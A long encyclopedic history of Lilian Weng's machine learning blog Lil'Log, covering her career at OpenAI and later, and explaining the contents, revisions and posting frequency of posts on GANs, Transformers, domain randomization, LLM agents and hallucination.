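# Lil'Log: a history of Lilian Weng's machine learning blog since 2017

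## What Lil'Log is and how it began in 2017

Lil'Log is the personal blog of Lilian Weng, an AI researcher who has spent most of her career since 2018 at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. She has written long technical articles there since 2017. Most are surveys that explain and organise many research papers on one machine learning subject and list the references at the end. The blog began with deep learning in general, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. It later shifted toward three subjects, which are defined below.

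Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. For instance, a game-playing program rewarded for each win comes to favour the moves that led there. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate text. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps. In Weng's recent posts, the word usually means an LLM with tools and memory. In a June 2023 post, Weng described such an agent as a model that splits a task into subgoals, stores and recalls information, and calls outside software for what it did not learn in training.

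### The stated purpose

On the front page, Weng calls the contents "learning notes" and jokes that readers can tell from the grammar mistakes how much ChatGPT was involved. In *Become a sponsor to Lilian*, on the code-sharing site GitHub, she describes a blog about the latest deep learning techniques. She hopes that both regular readers and chance visitors find it useful, and invites donations toward the snacks she eats while writing.

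Weng gave her fullest account of the blog's origin in OpenAI's December 2022 interview *The power of continuous learning*. She said that she had come to deep learning fairly late and still thought of herself as a "newbie". The idea of training a model to learn an algorithm, instead of designing one by hand, drew her to the field. She read so many papers that she could no longer keep them in order, so she started the blog to organise her notes. She also believed that the best way to learn something is to make sure one can teach it correctly and clearly. She had not expected a following among machine learning researchers.

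What Weng wrote at the time supports this account, which she gave almost six years later in a profile that her employer published. In the opening lines of her June 2017 overview of deep learning, she said that she had become curious about the field earlier that year, and that she was writing to document what she had learned and to give pointers to people with similar interests.

### Weng's career

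When the blog began, Weng worked at Affirm, a US company that lends shoppers money to pay in instalments, and she then moved to OpenAI. In the 2022 interview with OpenAI, she said she had spent her first two and a half years there on the Robotics team and had led Applied AI Research since the beginning of 2021, so she must have joined by about the middle of 2018. The Robotics team worked on getting a single human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. It trained the network controlling the hand by reinforcement learning in simulation, heavily randomizing the simulated conditions and using no real-world training data.

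Weng already worked on safety in her applied job. The projects she was proudest of included a set of tests for how readily language models produce hateful, sexual or violent text, and a classifier for detecting such content. She later led Safety Systems, the OpenAI team that worked on the safety of deployed models, and left the company in November 2024.

Weng next co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, announced in February 2025, with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Weng left in late July 2026, the fourth co-founder to do so within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (August 3). Days later, news broke that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI to build better AI, which then does the same.

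### Ten posts in half a year

Weng published the first post on June 21, 2017, and nine more before the year was out.

| Date in 2017 | Post | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| June 21 | An Overview of Deep Learning for Curious People | The main kinds of deep learning model and their uses |
| July 8 | Predict Stock Prices Using RNN: Part 1 | Building a recurrent neural network in code |
| July 22 | Predict Stock Prices Using RNN: Part 2 | Extending that network to many stocks |
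| August 1 | How to Explain the Prediction of a Machine Learning Model? | Finding out why a model gave a particular output |
| August 20 | From GAN to WGAN | Networks that learn to generate realistic data |
| September 28 | Anatomize Deep Learning with Information Theory | A theory of what happens inside a network during training |
| October 15 | Learning Word Embedding | Turning words into lists of numbers |
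| October 29 | Object Detection for Dummies Part 1 | Image processing before neural networks |
| December 15 | Object Detection for Dummies Part 2 | Early neural networks for recognising objects |
| December 31 | Object Detection for Dummies Part 3 | The R-CNN family of object detectors |

The overview grew out of a talk Weng gave at a meetup that Affirm hosted for a group of women in machine learning and data science. She began the written version with AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol the year before.

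Two and a half weeks later, on July 8, Weng published a tutorial with code for predicting stock prices. It uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step of a sequence to the next. She fed the network daily closing values of the S&P 500 index from January 1950 to June 2017, cut into short consecutive windows, and had it predict each window from the ones before. She held back the latest tenth of the data for testing. The first attempt failed badly because the index rises over the decades, and most of the test prices were higher than any in the training data. To fix this, she divided the prices in each window by the last price of the previous window, so that the network had to predict relative changes instead of price levels.

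Weng told readers that she had not tried hard to get good forecasts, since the point was to show how to build and train such a model. She also thanked a reader named Yury for catching a bug. She had been dividing by the last price of the same window, which is unknown at prediction time. The text also describes dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training so that a network does not rely too heavily on any of them. The printed code still has a bug that prevents it from applying dropout, because the function that builds each unit returns before the line that would add it.

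The August 1 post has the clearest link to Weng's job at Affirm. She wrote that the company was issuing tens of thousands of loans a day and that its model had to provide reasons whenever it rejected an applicant. She named this as one of her motives for reading about interpretability, the study of how to explain a model's outputs. LIME, one of the methods she covered, explains a single prediction by making many altered copies of the input, recording the model's output for each, and fitting a simple formula to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. In an example she took from the LIME paper, a classifier distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy on examples it had not seen, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "posting" and "host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Weng concluded that the model was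 not trustworthy despite its high accuracy.

For the rest of the year, Weng chose subjects more out of curiosity than for her employer's business. She wrote the September post because she had recently watched a talk by Naftali Tishby, who applied information theory to the training of neural networks. In October she covered ways of learning word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. One method arranges the vocabulary as a tree, so the number of steps needed to compute a word's probability during training grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a million words, that means about twenty left-or-right choices instead of a sum over all million.

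Weng next wrote a series on object detection, the task of finding and naming the things in an image. She began it by saying that she had never worked in computer vision and had no idea how a self-driving car tells a stop sign from a pedestrian in a red hat. She was writing the posts to make herself learn the mathematics, so Part 1 contains no deep learning.

### "From GAN to WGAN"

*From GAN to WGAN* (Weng, 2017) appeared on August 20, two months into the note-taking. It set out to explain why generative adversarial networks (GANs) are so hard to train and how a variant called the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) helps. A GAN is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one of them can produce convincing images or other data.

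The first network, the generator $G$, turns random numbers into a synthetic sample. The second, the discriminator $D$, takes a sample $x$ and outputs $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the real data. With $p_r$ for the distribution of real data and $p_g$ for that of the generator's output, both networks train on a single quantity:

$$L(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

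Training adjusts $D$ to make $L$ large, which means high probabilities for real samples and low ones for synthetic samples. It adjusts $G$ to make $L$ small, which means output that $D$ rates as real. For a fixed generator, as Weng derives, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_r(x)}{p_r(x)+p_g(x)}$$

If the generator ever matches the real data exactly, this equals 1/2 everywhere, and the discriminator can do no better than toss a coin.

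Putting $D^*$ back into $L$ gives $2D_{JS}(p_r\|p_g)-2\log 2$. The term $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. To compute it, one takes the average of the two distributions, $m=(p+q)/2$, and measures how far each lies from that average:

$$D_{JS}(p\|q)=\tfrac12\int p\log\frac{p}{m}+\tfrac12\int q\log\frac{q}{m}$$

This divergence is zero for identical distributions and $\log 2$ for distributions with no overlap. When the discriminator is ideal, training the generator amounts to reducing the divergence.

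The real and generated distributions usually don't overlap. Real photographs fill only a sliver of the space of possible pixel grids, because their contents are constrained. A dog, for example, has to have two ears and a tail. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into an image of 64 by 64 pixels can also reach only a sliver, and two slivers in so large a space will almost certainly not overlap. A perfect discriminator then exists. With one in place, $D_{JS}$ is $\log 2$, $L$ is zero, and small changes to the generator leave $L$ at zero. Neural networks learn by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to their weights improves the result, and here the generator has no gradient to follow. Weng reproduces an experiment by Martin Arjovsky and Léon Bottou, who held a generator fixed and trained a new discriminator against it. The gradient shrank quickly, in the best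 case by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 steps.

A weak discriminator does not solve the problem, because it gives the generator poor feedback. Training two networks at once is also difficult, which Weng illustrates with a toy game. One player adjusts $x$ to reduce $xy$ while the other adjusts $y$ to reduce $-xy$. The balance point is $x = y = 0$, but if the players move simultaneously, each step takes them a little further from it, and the oscillations grow.

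She bases her case for a different measure of distance on an example she credits to *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), the paper by Arjovsky, Soumith Chintala and Bottou that introduced the WGAN. In the example, two distributions lie on parallel vertical lines, each one unit long. $P$ is spread evenly along the line at $x=0$, and $Q$ is spread evenly along the line at $x=\theta$. A generator produces $Q$ and only has to learn to bring $\theta$ to zero.

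When $\theta$ is not zero, the lines share no point. On the first line, $Q$ contributes nothing to the average $m$, so $P$ is twice $m$ and the logarithm of their ratio is $\log 2$. The same holds for $Q$ on the second line. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is therefore $\tfrac12\log 2+\tfrac12\log 2=\log 2$, whether the lines are one unit apart or a thousandth of a unit. It drops to zero only when they coincide. A generator that is nearly right gets the same score as one that is far off, and the score doesn't indicate which direction would improve it.

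The Wasserstein distance behaves differently. It is also called the earth mover's distance because it treats a distribution as a pile of dirt and measures the least work needed to reshape it into another, where work is the amount of dirt times the distance it travels. Weng starts with four piles in a row, holding 3, 2, 1 and 4 shovelfuls, to be turned into piles of 1, 2, 4 and 3. Two shovelfuls go from the first pile to the second, two from the second to the third, and one from the fourth to the third, for a total of 5. In the parallel lines example, every point of $P$ has to slide sideways by $|\theta|$, so the distance is $|\theta|$. A generator can learn from this distance because its slope is equally steep at every gap and always shows which direction closes the gap.

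Nobody can check every possible way of moving the dirt for real images, so the WGAN uses an equivalent formula. The second network learns a function $f$ whose average over real samples exceeds its average over synthetic ones by as much as possible, with a cap on how steeply $f$ may change. It no longer sorts real from fake. To keep $f$ from getting too steep, training limits each of that network's weights to a narrow range, such as −0.01 to 0.01, after every update. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou concluded in *Wasserstein GAN* that the method made training more stable and eliminated mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing the same few outputs.

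Weng refers readers to another blog for a proof that the two formulas are equivalent. She also wrongly states that any function with a continuous derivative everywhere has a cap on its steepness. The function $x^2$ has a continuous derivative, but its slope grows without limit. The error does not affect the parallel-lines argument, but it was still in the April 2019 version.

In April 2018, eight months after the post was published, Sean Welleck of New York University used its diagram in a slide comparing distances between distributions and gave the blog's address as the source (Welleck, 2018, *(W)GANs*). A reader named Yoonju translated the post into Korean that September. On April 18, 2019, Weng added a note that the post was also available on arXiv, a server where researchers share papers before peer review. The arXiv version lists OpenAI as her affiliation and is still labeled "work in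 progress".

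## How a post is written and revised, and how often one appears

### The parts of a survey post

Most of Weng's posts since 2018 are surveys that open with a definition or a puzzle. *Some Math behind Neural Tangent Kernel* (Weng, 2022), for instance, opens with the observation that neural networks often do well on new data even when they have more adjustable parameters than training examples. Exceptions include the coding tutorial *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models with Tensorflow + OpenAI Gym* (Weng, 2018).

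*The Transformer Family* (Weng, 2020) has nearly all the usual parts of a Lil'Log post. It surveys attempts to make the Transformer, the network design behind almost every large language model, handle longer inputs more efficiently. Weng explains in two sentences why she is returning to the subject, then gives a table of contents and a list of sixteen mathematical symbols. The papers she covers use different letters for the same things, so she translates them into the notation on this list.

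Next she defines attention, the mechanism at the centre of the Transformer. A network with self-attention processes each position in a text by taking a weighted average of information from other positions. For every position it computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. Stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, these give

$$\text{attn}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

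where $d_k$ is the length of each key. The product $QK^\top$ contains a score for every pair of positions. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the weights determine how much of each value goes into the average. Since every position has a score with every other, doubling the length of the text quadruples the work.

Weng groups the remaining papers by the problem they address, and usually describes the weakness before the fix. The original Transformer, for example, processes long text in separate segments of fixed length. Nothing carries over from one segment to the next, so the model has almost no context for the first few words of each. Transformer-XL keeps its internal results from the previous segment and attends to them as well. This would cause confusion if positions were still numbered from the start of each segment, as in the original design,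 because the third word of one segment would have the same position as the third word of the next. Transformer-XL therefore encodes the distance between two words instead of their absolute positions.

A later section, on time and memory, covers the Sparse Transformer, in which each position attends to only some of the earlier ones. In one pattern, it attends to the positions just before it and every $\ell$-th position further back. Information from any earlier position can still reach it in two steps. For 16,384 positions, the longest length she mentions, ordinary attention computes about 134 million scores each time the model applies it. With $\ell=128$, the sparse pattern computes roughly 256 per position, or about 4 million in total.

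Many of the figures come from the papers, with a credit in the caption. Under one borrowed diagram in the 2023 version of one post, Weng warns that she uses a different letter for position than the original does. Her prose is informal. In a 2018 post she defines an autoencoder as a network with a narrow layer in the middle, then adds "oops" and admits that the definition probably doesn't fit one of the main types the post covers.

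*The Transformer Family* ends with twelve references and a citation for readers to copy, which lists the blog as the journal and uses its old "lil-log" address. Weng has since moved the blog, and the GitHub page for the old version, *Lilian's Blog*, is marked "Deprecated now". She has kept the format, and *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) also has a table of contents, a citation and a reference list, plus an appendix of useful benchmarks.

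### Revision

Weng often changes a post after publishing it and records the change in a dated revision note at the top. *Generalized Language Models* (Weng, 2019) has six of these notes. It surveys models that learn from large amounts of unlabelled text before anyone adapts them to a particular task. Weng published it on January 31, 2019, and two weeks later, on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, she added that model and the older ULMFiT. She added ALBERT in February 2020, RoBERTa in October, and T5 and GPT-3 that December, with a separate note for each. The last note, dated November 13, 2021, records the addition of XLNet, BART and ELECTRA and an update to the summary.

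Weng added GPT-2 to the post unusually quickly. She took seven months to add GPT-3 and more than two years to add XLNet, so readers could never assume that the post covered all the main models of the day. Its coverage also ends a year before ChatGPT.

Other notes record corrections and rearrangements. In July 2019 Weng corrected her use of the term "self-attention" in *Attention? Attention!* (2018). In May 2021 she removed a year-old section from a post on self-supervised learning and pointed readers to a full post on the section's subject, published the same day. She added to *Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2018), a post on a family of RL methods, six times up to October 2020. It is the longest post on the blog, with an estimated reading time of 52 minutes.

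Weng rebuilt *The Transformer Family* instead of just adding to it, and published *Version 2.0* as a separate post on January 27, 2023. She described it as a superset of the old version, about twice as long. The estimated reading time rose from 25 minutes to 45. She left the original online with a note directing readers to the new post.

| Subject | 2020 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic design | Separate headings for attention, multi-head attention and the Transformer | One heading, "Transformer Basics" |
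| Encoding word order | Two methods under the Transformer heading, a third under Transformer-XL | Four methods together under "Transformer Basics" |
| Handling longer text | "Improved Attention Span" | "Longer Context", with new parts on external memory and on scores adjusted for distance |
| Recurrence (reusing the same layer repeatedly) | Its own heading | Part of "Longer Context" |

The biggest change is in how Weng treats a paper with more than one idea. In 2020 she described Transformer-XL in one place. In 2023 she split the description, putting the model's encoding of distance with other ways to represent word order and its memory of earlier segments with other kinds of memory. Readers can now compare methods more easily, but it is harder to read about any one model from start to finish.

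One of the methods she added is rotary position embedding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, then

$$(R_iq)^\top(R_jk)=q^\top R_{j-i}k$$

The score therefore depends on the distance $j-i$ and not on the two words' absolute positions. Another addition, kNN-LM, pairs a language model with a searchable store of text. To predict the next word, it finds passages similar to the current one, checks which words followed them, and blends the result with the model's prediction.

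*Version 2.0* also fixed an error that is not listed in the revision note. In *The Transformer Family*, Weng had given BERT as an example of a decoder-only Transformer, the type that generates text one piece at a time. BERT is encoder-only, meaning that it processes a whole passage at once and is not designed to generate text.

### Republication

Weng has also republished posts elsewhere. *How to Train Really Large Models on Many GPUs?* appeared on the blog on September 24, 2021. Most AI training runs on chips called GPUs, and the largest models do not fit into one GPU's memory. In data parallelism, the simplest arrangement, every GPU has a full copy of the model and works on a different share of the data, and the GPUs then combine their updates. This speeds up training but does not help when the model is too big for one GPU.

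Pipeline parallelism solves that problem by placing successive layers on different GPUs. Later layers have to wait for earlier ones, so the system splits each batch into small pieces to keep several GPUs busy at once. Tensor parallelism divides the calculations inside a single layer. The post also covers ways to save memory, such as recomputing intermediate results when needed instead of storing them.

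In March 2022 Weng added expert choice routing, a method for models that contain many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each word. Normally each word goes to the experts that score highest for it, which can overload some and leave others idle. With expert choice, each expert takes a fixed number of words.

In a note dated June 10, 2022, Weng wrote that "Greg and I" had written a shorter and upgraded version of the post for OpenAI's blog, titled *Techniques for Training Large Neural Networks*. Personal Learnings' *Lil'Log*, a set of unsigned summaries of the posts, identifies the co-author as Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders. The company thus published a version of Weng's personal notes under its own name less than nine months after the post appeared. Weng had already put *From GAN to WGAN* on arXiv in 2019, calling it a "paper" in the abstract. Publishing on OpenAI's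 blog or arXiv does not involve formal peer review.

### How often posts appear

Weng published 51 posts between June 2017 and July 2026. The archive gives a date and an estimated reading time for each.

| Year | Posts | Median reading time (minutes) | Shortest to longest (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (from June) | 10 | 12 | 7–21 |
| 2018 | 9 | 21 | 10–52 |
| 2019 | 6 | 22 | 14–38 |
| 2020 | 5 | 32 | 24–36 |
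| 2021 | 6 | 28.5 | 21–42 |
| 2022 | 4 | 23 | 17–28 |
| 2023 | 5 | 31 | 9–45 |
| 2024 | 4 | 24.5 | 20–37 |
| 2025 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2026 (to early December) | 1 | 28 | 28 |

The 2017 times exclude the post on word embeddings. All the times are for the posts as revised, so some older posts were shorter when they first appeared.

Weng began publishing less often after 2018, and the pace dropped again after 2024. From 2019 to 2024, she published four to six posts a year. Longer posts partly made up for the first drop. The six posts from 2021 take 181 minutes to read in total, compared with 218 for the nine from 2018. Longer posts did not make up for the second drop. She published nothing for fourteen months between *Why We Think* on May 1, 2025, and a post on July 4, 2026, which appears to be her latest. Her longest gap before that was about five months.

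It is unclear why she slowed down. *Lilian Weng summarizes 35 papers on Harness Engineering for RSI*, a July 2026 issue of Latent Space's AINews newsletter, linked the rarity of her posts to her role as a co-founder. The dates fit, since she published only two posts during her time at Thinking Machines Lab. But a startup cannot explain the first drop, which came soon after she joined OpenAI. That new job may have contributed, but her posts were also getting longer at the time, and the dates alone don't show how much each factor mattered.

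The counts do rule out the explanation that she spent the time revising old posts instead. The archive shows fifteen revision notes dated 2020, four dated 2022 and one dated 2024. The 2024 note is from April, when she updated her 2021 post on diffusion models, a method for generating images, the day after publishing a sequel about video.

### Limits of the format

Weng writes these surveys alone, and no journal editor or anonymous referee has to approve them. In the front-page summaries, she thanks Ian Kivlichan for pointers and feedback on her 2024 post about human data, and John Schulman, then her colleague at Thinking Machines Lab, for feedback and direct edits on *Why We Think*. Comments from people she knows can catch mistakes, but they are not independent review. Readers have also caught some, as Yury did in the stock-price tutorial. Even so, the wrong claim about BERT stood for almost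 three years, and the wrong claim about steepness in the GAN post was still there when she put the post on arXiv.

Weng also chooses the papers alone. A formal systematic review describes how the literature was searched and why papers were left out, but *The Transformer Family* includes no such account. Readers can use the references to check her summary of a paper, but not to find papers she missed.

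Weng can revise her posts after publication, which gives them an advantage over conventional papers, which rarely change. In 2021, ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, held a workshop on that problem called *Beyond Static Papers*, with Weng as an invited speaker. But a post stays current only if she keeps updating it, and her updates do not reach copies on other sites. An archived copy of *The Transformer Family* on the writer Gwern Branwen's website still describes BERT as a decoder-only model. On Weng's own site, that post links to its newer version, but *Generalized Language Models* does not link to anything more recent.

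## Posts from the first OpenAI years, 2018 to 2024

Weng published 38 posts between January 2018 and October 2024. About two in five covered a subject close to her job at the time.

For that figure, a post counts as close to the job if its main subject, judged by the title and opening, also appears in accounts of the work Weng was then doing. For robotics, the matching subjects are RL, training in simulation, and meta-learning (training a system to pick up new tasks quickly). For applied research and safety, they are language models and how to build, run and control them. A post that matches only a job she took later, up to 2024, goes in the middle column. The two later jobs share a row because both dealt with language models and their safe use.

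| Job at the time | Close to the current job | Close to a later job | No visible link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before robotics (January–May 2018) | 0 | 4: bandit problems, introduction to RL, policy gradients, RL in code | 0 |
| Robotics (June 2018–2020) | 5: meta-learning, domain randomization, meta-RL, curricula for RL, exploration in RL | 4: attention, generalized language models, the Transformer family, question answering | 7: autoencoders, flow-based models, object detection, overfitting, evolution strategies, self-supervised learning, neural architecture search |
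| Applied research and safety (2021–October 2024) | 11: controllable text, toxicity, training large models, visual language models, faster inference, the Transformer family 2.0, prompting, agents, adversarial attacks, human data, hallucination | 0 | 7: contrastive learning, diffusion models, video diffusion, neural tangent kernel, three on scarce labelled data |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 14 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Weng co-wrote *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, August 2018), so she may have joined OpenAI early enough for some of the four RL posts from January to May to count as close to her job. The three posts on scarce labelled data may also be related to her job, since the applied team was building a classifier for unwanted content, which needs labelled examples. Moving all seven would raise the first total from 16 to 23. On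 the other hand, the "language models" category is broad, and the post on visual language models is in the first column only because of that.

Weng's posts covered subjects related to her work at OpenAI much less often in the robotics years (5 of 16) than afterwards (11 of 18). She may not have been trying to match the two. In OpenAI's 2022 interview with her, she said she encouraged her team to keep learning whether or not the subject related to their current projects, because ideas from one field often inspire another.

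### Robotics: training in many simulations at once

The post that most closely matches a project is *Domain Randomization for Sim2Real Transfer* (Weng, 2019). RL needs a huge number of attempts, which are slow and expensive on a physical robot, so engineers often train in a simulator. The resulting policy, the rule that picks the robot's next action, tends to fail on the real machine because the simulator has some friction or mass slightly wrong or models collisions between soft surfaces badly.

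Engineers can measure the real robot and calibrate the simulator to match. Weng points out that this is expensive, and that a machine's properties shift with temperature and wear. Domain randomization gives up on a perfect match. It varies the simulator's settings from one training attempt to the next, so that the policy has to cope with all of them, in the hope that the real world will look like just another variation. The settings can include lighting, colours and camera position as well as mass, friction and delays. Weng writes the objective as

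$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\Xi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta,\,e_\xi}\big[R(\tau)\big]\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $\xi$ is one combination of settings from the allowed range $\Xi$. The simulator with those settings is $e_\xi$, one attempt at the task is $\tau$, and $R(\tau)$ is the reward for that attempt. The inner average is over repeated attempts under the same settings, and the outer average is over all the settings.

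Suppose half the simulations have a rough cube and half a slippery one. A policy that scores 10 with the rough cube and 0 with the slippery one averages 5. A policy that scores 7 with either cube averages 7, so training favours it, even though it handles the rough cube less well. A policy can also have a high average score and still fail under settings that rarely come up.

Weng illustrates the method with the Robotics team's own work from 2018, in which a robot hand had to turn a block to 50 random orientations in succession. At first the hand could barely hold the block for five seconds. In slides on the project, OpenAI reported a median of 0 successes without randomization and 13 with it. A policy with memory of earlier moments reached 13, while versions without memory reached 3 or 3.5. Weng's explanation is that memory lets a policy infer the properties of its environment during an attempt.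 The first successful rotation took much longer than later ones.

Someone still had to choose the ranges. If they are too narrow, the policy fails on the real robot, and if too wide, it may never learn the task. Weng surveyed several methods for choosing the ranges automatically, but objected that those relying on results from the target task would need far too many trials on a real robot.

Five months later, her own team published *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), which introduced automatic domain randomization. The method begins with a single simulation calibrated to the physical hand. The training program regularly sets one property, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. It widens the range by a fixed step if the average result over enough tests is good, and narrows it if the result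 is poor. Gravity ended up varying between 6 and 14 metres per second squared, compared with about 9.8 on Earth. The policy accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

Weng helped build the vision system that located the cube, apply the new method to it, and write the paper. According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the hand succeeded 60% of the time when the cube needed 15 face rotations and 20% of the time for the hardest scrambles, which need 26. An existing solver worked out which faces to turn, so the networks only had to sense the cube and move it. The project had been running since May 2017, so Weng wrote the post in the middle of it, and in this case her job almost certainly led to the post. Stanford (2026) still covered the technique in a lecture on moving robot skills from simulation to reality.

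### Applied research: agents

Weng's June 2023 post, *LLM Powered Autonomous Agents*, is less closely connected to her work. Six months earlier, her team had been looking for the best ways to deploy language models, and agents are one way to use them. But she opened the post with AutoGPT, GPT-Engineer and BabyAGI, demonstration programs by outside developers that she called inspiring. She may also have been moving into safety by then.

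The post divides an agent into planning, memory and tool use, with a language model in control. Suppose a user asks for help arranging a trip to a conference. The model first plans by splitting the job into finding a flight, booking a hotel and updating a calendar. Its short-term memory is its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, which holds the request and what has happened so far.

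Long-term memory is a separate store that might contain a note from last year that this user prefers aisle seats. The system represents each note as a list of numbers, $x_i$, and the current question as another list, $q$. It retrieves the notes with the largest inner product, $q^\top x_i$, which is used as a measure of relevance. Comparing the question with millions of notes takes too long, so most systems use an approximate search that is much faster and only slightly less accurate.

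Next the model writes a request to a flight-search tool, with the dates filled in, and the tool's reply goes into the context window. In ReAct, one of the methods Weng describes, the model repeatedly writes down a thought, takes an action and reads the result. If the hotel is full, the model reads that next and can change the plan. In the ReAct paper's experiments, this method did better than a version that acted without writing down its thoughts.

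Weng thanked ChatGPT for helping her draft the section on memory. She also discussed ChemCrow, a 2023 system that gave a language model 13 chemistry tools. A language model grading the answers rated ChemCrow and plain GPT-4 about equally, but human experts rated ChemCrow far higher. Weng suggested that a model without the expertise to do a task may also be unable to identify flaws in an answer.

The limits Weng described were those of agents in 2023, and they are a poor guide to what later agents can do. Context windows were short, and AutoGPT's instructions said that the model could hold only about 4,000 words and should save anything important to a file. Models had trouble changing a plan after an unexpected error. They also made formatting mistakes when they called tools, which is why much of the code in the demonstration programs parsed the model's output.

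The three-part scheme caught on among people teaching and building agents. In *An Introduction of LLM-Powered Autonomous Agents*, a talk from that November, the graduate student 余 (2023) covered planning, memory and tool use in Weng's order and, like her, numbered them as components. Two years later, in *LLM-Powered Autonomous Agents*, the software engineer Pan (2025) listed the same three as the subsystems that a genuine agent requires and complained that most teams got only one of them right. LangChain, a toolkit for building software on language models, used the post as sample text in its documentation. However, a talk, a blog post and a software manual are weak evidence of influence on research, and the division is simple enough that other people could have arrived at it independently.

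### Safety: hallucination

Weng wrote in *Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (October 2023) that she and her team at OpenAI had worked hard to build safe default behaviour into the model. *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs* (Weng, 2024), published nine months later, covers a different problem with deployed models.

People had begun to use "hallucination" for almost any mistake by a language model. Weng restricted it to fabricated output that has no support, and distinguished two kinds. An in-context hallucination conflicts with material in the prompt. For example, a model might summarize a report of falling sales by writing that sales rose. An extrinsic hallucination, such as an invented date of birth for a real person, has no support in the model's training data.

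Nobody can search all of a model's training data each time it answers, so Weng treats that data as a stand-in for knowledge of the world and asks whether outside sources can confirm the answer. This method is imperfect, because a model that repeats a popular myth may match its training data and still be wrong. Weng adds that a model should answer "I don't know" when that is true.

One measure she covers comes from FactualityPrompt, a benchmark that uses Wikipedia as its reference. A program finds the names of people, places and other specific things in the model's text, and looks for each of them in the relevant article:

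$$\text{error rate}=\frac{\text{named items missing from the article}}{\text{named items in the model's text}}$$

If a model mentions ten such items in a paragraph about Marie Curie and the article lacks two of them, the error rate is 20%. This measure takes little compute but is crude. It would miss the false statement that Curie was born in Paris, because the article mentions Paris, and it would count a true detail as an error if the article left it out. The benchmark therefore also checks whether sentences from Wikipedia support the model's sentences.

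One cause of hallucination Weng discusses is fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a use such as answering questions. Models are slower to learn examples that contain facts new to them, and they hallucinate more after learning those examples. Models performed best when they had learned most of the examples that matched their existing knowledge and only a few of the others.

That finding suggests that, when fine-tuning a model on factual questions, developers can replace answers written by people with answers drawn from what the model already knows. This avoids training it to state things it has no basis for. They can then train the model on pairs of answers to prefer the more accurate one. These steps give the model no new knowledge and can only make it less likely to make claims beyond what it knows.

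In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) combined new tests for extrinsic hallucination with existing tests for the in-context kind, which they call intrinsic. They built the benchmark around an explicit classification because the lack of a shared framework had made earlier results hard to compare. The distinction Weng used, which predates her post, is therefore still useful, but researchers have yet to agree on one set of definitions.

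### Posts that fit the jobs badly

*Reducing Toxicity in Language Models* appeared in March 2021, long before Weng led Safety Systems. Weng opened the post by writing that models pick up toxic behaviour and biases from the internet, and that deploying them safely requires strong control over what they generate. The table lists the post as close to her job because of the applied team's safety projects. But Weng published it within about three months of taking over the team, so her reading for the post may have influenced those projects at least as much as the reverse.

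The posts on diffusion models match none of her job titles. A diffusion model learns to generate images by reversing a process that gradually buries them in random noise. In the notation of the 2021 post, *What are Diffusion Models?*, a noisy version of an image $x_0$ after $t$ steps is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 towards 0 as the steps go on. A network learns to estimate the noise in $x_t$. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and uses those estimates to remove it a little at a time.

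In *Diffusion Models for Video Generation* (April 2024), Weng treated an image as a video with one frame. She described video as harder to generate because successive frames have to be consistent with each other and good video data is more difficult to collect.

Curiosity about a fast-moving field explains the two posts better than either of Weng's jobs at OpenAI does, though the company had an interest in the subject. In August 2022, she added GLIDE and unCLIP, both OpenAI image systems, to the 2021 post. That December she told OpenAI's interviewer about her work on reducing social bias in DALL·E, the company's image generator, which had drawn only women when asked for a nurse. But she had published the first version of the post more than a year before adding those systems, and by April 2024, when the second appeared, she was working on safety.

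### Did the whole field move?

Weng gave none of her twelve posts between August 2020 and late January 2023 the "reinforcement learning" tag. The gap could reflect machine learning's wider shift from reinforcement learning to language models in these years, or Weng's own move from robotics to applied language models at the beginning of 2021.

While she was still working in robotics, Weng wrote four posts about language models or the technology behind them, and developments in the field explain those posts better than her job does. She opened *Generalized Language Models* in January 2019 by remarking on the previous year's "amazing progress" in getting computers to handle language. She also mentioned outside events in later openings, citing the agent demonstrations in June 2023 and the launch of ChatGPT that October.

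Trends in the field explain less about why Weng chose particular subjects within a period. Her job at OpenAI is a better explanation for two of them. In May 2019 she could have written about many RL topics, and she picked the one her team was using to train its robot hand. In March 2021 she wrote about toxicity, well before ChatGPT made chatbot safety a public issue.

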